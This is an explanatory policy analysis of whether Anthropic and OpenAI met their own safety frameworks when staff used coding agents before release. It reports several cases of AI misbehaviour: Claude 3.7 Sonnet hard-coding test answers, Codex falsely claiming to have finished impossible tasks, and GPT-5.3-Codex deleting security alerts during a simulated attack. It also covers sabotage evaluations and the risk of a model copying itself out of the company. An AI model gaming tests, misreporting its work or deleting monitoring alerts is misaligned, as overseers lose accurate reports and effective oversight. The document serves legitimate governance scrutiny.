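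Anthropic's next full assessment was due six months after its last one. If it did one for the October 2024 model, the next was due in April 2025, after Claude Code's launch. If the last one was before 24 August 2024, the next was due before the launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment early, but the published accounts of Claude Code's first months don't mention one.

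Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case because it was a new model, which staff probably used before its release. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on deployment after seeing the test results, but the policy's glossary did not define "deployment". If the term covered giving a model to employees, the two executives had to approve that first, but if it covered only public release, staff could use the model during testing. Before 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a new version as soon as someone judged it ready, which fits the narrower meaning better.

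Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the company tested six versions of the model, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the final release. The released model solved 23% of a set of hard programming tasks, well below the 50% that would have raised concern. On a METR task that involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file, it succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts (13%), closer to the limit of 20%. Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were enough. These results make it unlikely that staff had been using a model that needed stronger safeguards, but they don't establish that Anthropic ran the tests before giving staff access.

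Anthropic mentioned Claude Code in the card as a setting where the model sometimes cheated on programming tests, for example by writing the expected answer into the code. Automated checks of training records caught this behaviour. "User testing" had missed it because it was rare, though Anthropic did not say whether those users were employees. Anthropic did not discuss engineers' everyday use of the model in its account of the release decision.

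Later cards covered staff use at greater length. In May 2025, Anthropic's tests of Claude 4's autonomy included a survey of internal model use. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has sections on reports from internal pilot use and on automated monitoring of pilot use of Claude Code. So by then Anthropic was monitoring at least some use before release.

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic did not promise the public any information about a model that stayed inside the company. If it chose not to release a model, it said it would "likely" share the test details with a US government body instead.

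### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in force when staff tried the company's early coding prototypes. In it, OpenAI promised to deploy a model only if its risk rating was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. But the framework defined deployment as ways of "releasing a technology for external impact", which excluded giving a model to employees. It defined development as activities "to enhance the technology". Under a literal reading of these definitions, an engineer who used o3 to fix a web page was neither deploying nor developing the model.

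OpenAI still had to test its models, whoever was using them. It promised to evaluate them before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. If a model's risk was "high" before safeguards were applied, OpenAI also had to tighten security, which might include "immediately restricting access to a limited nameset of people". This restriction could have kept most staff from using the model, although its purpose was to prevent theft and leaks.

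OpenAI had foreseen agents like Codex. Its example of "high" autonomy was a model that could write an OpenAI pull request to train a new model better at editing code. OpenAI treated this as an ability to test for, and set no separate rule for employees giving ordinary work to less capable agents.

### The April 2025 revision and codex-1

OpenAI replaced its earlier framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and Codex CLI. The new framework applied to new deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards did not address. One example was agentic systems, "including significant agents deployed only internally", if they represented "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". In unclear cases, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decided whether the framework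 applied.

The team had started writing the Codex cloud agent shortly before the change, so most staff use before launch probably fell under the new framework.

The new clause on internal agents probably did not apply to the cloud agent. Its model, codex-1, was a fine-tuned version of o3, which had not reached the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. Under the framework, a fine-tuned version of such a model ordinarily needed no extra safety measures unless OpenAI had reason to expect a significant gain in ability. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reported that codex-1 performed about as well as o3 on a standard programming benchmark, and that the Safety Advisory Group had placed it below High in all three areas.

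One could object that the clause concerned "systems", and that a model working alone in a container for half an hour can do more than one would expect from its benchmark score. OpenAI based its published reasoning mainly on the comparison with o3, and did not say there whether the Safety Advisory Group reached its conclusion before employees started using the agent.

The addendum comes closest to mentioning staff use when it describes a finding from "early testing". When OpenAI gave Codex a very difficult or impossible task, such as changing code that did not exist, it often claimed to have finished. After further training, it correctly reported failure on 85% of such tasks, up from 15%. OpenAI did not identify the testers, but any employees who used an earlier version would have had to check its claims carefully.

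### GPT-5.3-Codex and the rule on internal use

OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. For a model rated High in self-improvement, it required only security controls, although that ability is the one most closely connected with coding agents at an AI company. For a model rated High in biology, it required security controls and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse.

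The cybersecurity rule first mattered with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains in a section on internal deployment that a model skilled at hacking could be more likely to succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI had no evidence that this model was inclined to do either. It dated the start of its internal monitoring to about September 2025, a month earlier than its March 2026 account implies. OpenAI conceded that checking sessions only afterwards would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, which its framework uses to show that protections are sufficient.

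Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards it had promised. The promise was about staff use, although the accusation was about a public release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, it had called its framework "ambiguous" on this point and promised clearer wording. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording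 "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. The risk description in its table refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI also said it would choose safeguards after working out how harm could happen in a particular deployment. A model that cannot act alone for long has fewer ways to cause harm.

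But the requirement, in the next column, does not mention autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can use to argue that a model is safe from misalignment. This suggests that low autonomy was one way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI still had to argue this in a Safeguards Report, so the critics' reading is more natural. The practical difference may be small if the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the same evidence either way.

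That evidence was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on benchmarks such as TerminalBench. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model gained access to the network's security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. OpenAI wrote that such results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

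Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, told the model to sabotage other models' training. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and beat human experts. Apollo rarely saw it deceive anyone covertly, but warned that its greater skill could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI made that kind of argument about autonomy.

The case for the weeks before launch also depends on how many employees had access to the model. OpenAI's table does not define "large-scale", and the company has not published how many employees used early versions. It is also unclear when OpenAI first thought that GPT-5.3-Codex might reach the High level.

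A more serious dispute followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed OpenAI model appeared to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the one above High. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it never releases the model.

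### No breach shown, or compliance shown?

A company may have broken its rules even if outsiders have no evidence of a breach. To check, they would need to know when staff got each model, what tests the company had finished by then, and who had approved access.

| Staff use | Framework in force | Evidence of a breach | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with public models, from late 2024 | Anthropic's October 2024 policy | None | Incomplete: no published decision on whether the new harness called for an assessment |
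| Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release | Anthropic's October 2024 policy | None, if deployment meant public release | Partial: tests on six versions, but no date for staff access |
| Early OpenAI prototypes | OpenAI's 2023 framework | None, since staff use was not deployment | Little was required for staff use itself |
| Codex cloud agent with codex-1 | Both OpenAI frameworks in turn | None | Partial: a finding below High, published at launch |
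| Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Disputed | Disputed: OpenAI relied on substitute tests of autonomy |

Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. A review covering these months would be much better evidence than a system card, because the reviewers could compare the dates of tests with the dates of staff access.

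### California's SB 53

SB 53 made some of these promises enforceable. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about compliance. The law focuses on harms involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex.

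The law also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

If SB 53 had applied in November 2024, Anthropic could still have given its engineers Claude Code without getting permission or telling the public how many were using it. Its safety policy already covered employee use in general terms, and the company was much smaller and may not have met the law's revenue threshold. The law would have made more difference to OpenAI in early 2025, because its framework did not treat staff use as deployment.

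SB 53 took effect about five weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, so the law covered at least the last part of the model's use before launch. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed. That freedom is also the law's main weakness, because a company that covers the required subjects but promises little about staff use has less to violate.

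The groups arguing about SB 53 have their own interests. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists Encode, under its earlier name, Encode Justice, as a sponsor of the bill. OpenAI lobbied against the bill that year. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

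### Europe, current frameworks and Congress

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice published that July explains how to meet them. The duties took effect after Claude Code and codex-1 had launched, but before GPT-5.3-Codex did. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that links to the code and covers models that a company develops, puts on the market or uses itself. The sample is not part of the code, but a developer that adopted its wording would be promising to manage risks from staff use too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes account of guidance from the European Commission and lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among its "systemic risk" categories.

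Anthropic has rebuilt its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. Version 3.0 (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview. The report Anthropic published in August, under version 3.4 (2026), assessed a model that only staff could use. In 2024 the company had expected to send details of such a model to the government rather than publish them.

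Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI by early December 2026. That month, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not stop employees from using the model earlier. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how staff use a model before its launch. The act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
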